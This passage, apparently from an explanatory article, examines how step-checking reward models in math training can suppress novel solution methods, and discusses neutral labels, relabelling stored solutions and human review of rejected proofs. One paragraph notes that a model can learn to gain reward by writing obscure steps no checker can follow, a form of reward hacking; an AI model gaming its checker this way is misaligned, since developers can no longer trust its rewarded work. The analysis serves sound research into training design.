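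### Neutral labels and second opinions

A checker could mark unfamiliar steps neutral, and the reward rule could then ignore them. If half of the rejections of unfamiliar steps in the worked example became neutral labels, each such step would avoid rejection 70% of the time. The new method would then earn a reward 25.0% of the time, just above the conventional method's 24.5%.

PRM800K's neutral label, which was reserved for steps that were easy to verify, doesn't serve this purpose. A useful neutral label needs a checker that can detect when it is confused, which GPT-4o failed to do in the problem about the two bags.

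If developers leave solutions with a neutral step out of training, the new method still loses ground, because training continues to reward the conventional method. If they let neutral steps pass, a model can learn to write steps that no checker can follow. Requiring a correct final answer limits this abuse. Without that requirement, a model can earn rewards for obscure steps, much as it can for the word "python".

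Developers can also store rejected solutions and relabel them when a better checker arrives, since the model may no longer produce many by then. After five rounds in the worked example, about 3% of groups of eight solutions would contain one that used the new method. If a better checker then accepted the unfamiliar steps 90% of the time, the method would take eleven rounds to return to half of all solutions. A method that had vanished completely would not return unless developers had stored examples or the model rediscovered it by chance.

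Relabelling helps only if the later checker has learned something the earlier one had not. A checker trained on the old labels would learn to reject the same steps, and one trained on the model's recent work would have almost no examples of the new method. Newer checkers may still learn it from published mathematics or from people. Relabelling could also fix ordinary mistakes. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

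### When there is no answer to check

In most proofs, the conclusion is known in advance, so reaching it can't override a bad label. The new method's higher success rate then matters only if the checker can tell valid solutions from flawed ones. If it can't, and accepts both at the rates in the worked example, the new method passes 13.6% of the time and the conventional one 81.7%, regardless of their success rates of 60% and 30%. The new method would pass more often only if the checker accepted its unfamiliar steps more readily than familiar ones.

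A correct translation into Lean would give a trustworthy outcome. Without one, developers need people to read some of the rejected proofs. A random sample will often miss a rare method. If 1% of rejected proofs use it, a random sample of 100 will include none of them 37% of the time. Readers would find such methods sooner by starting with the rejected proofs that least resemble the accepted ones, even though most of those will probably be wrong.
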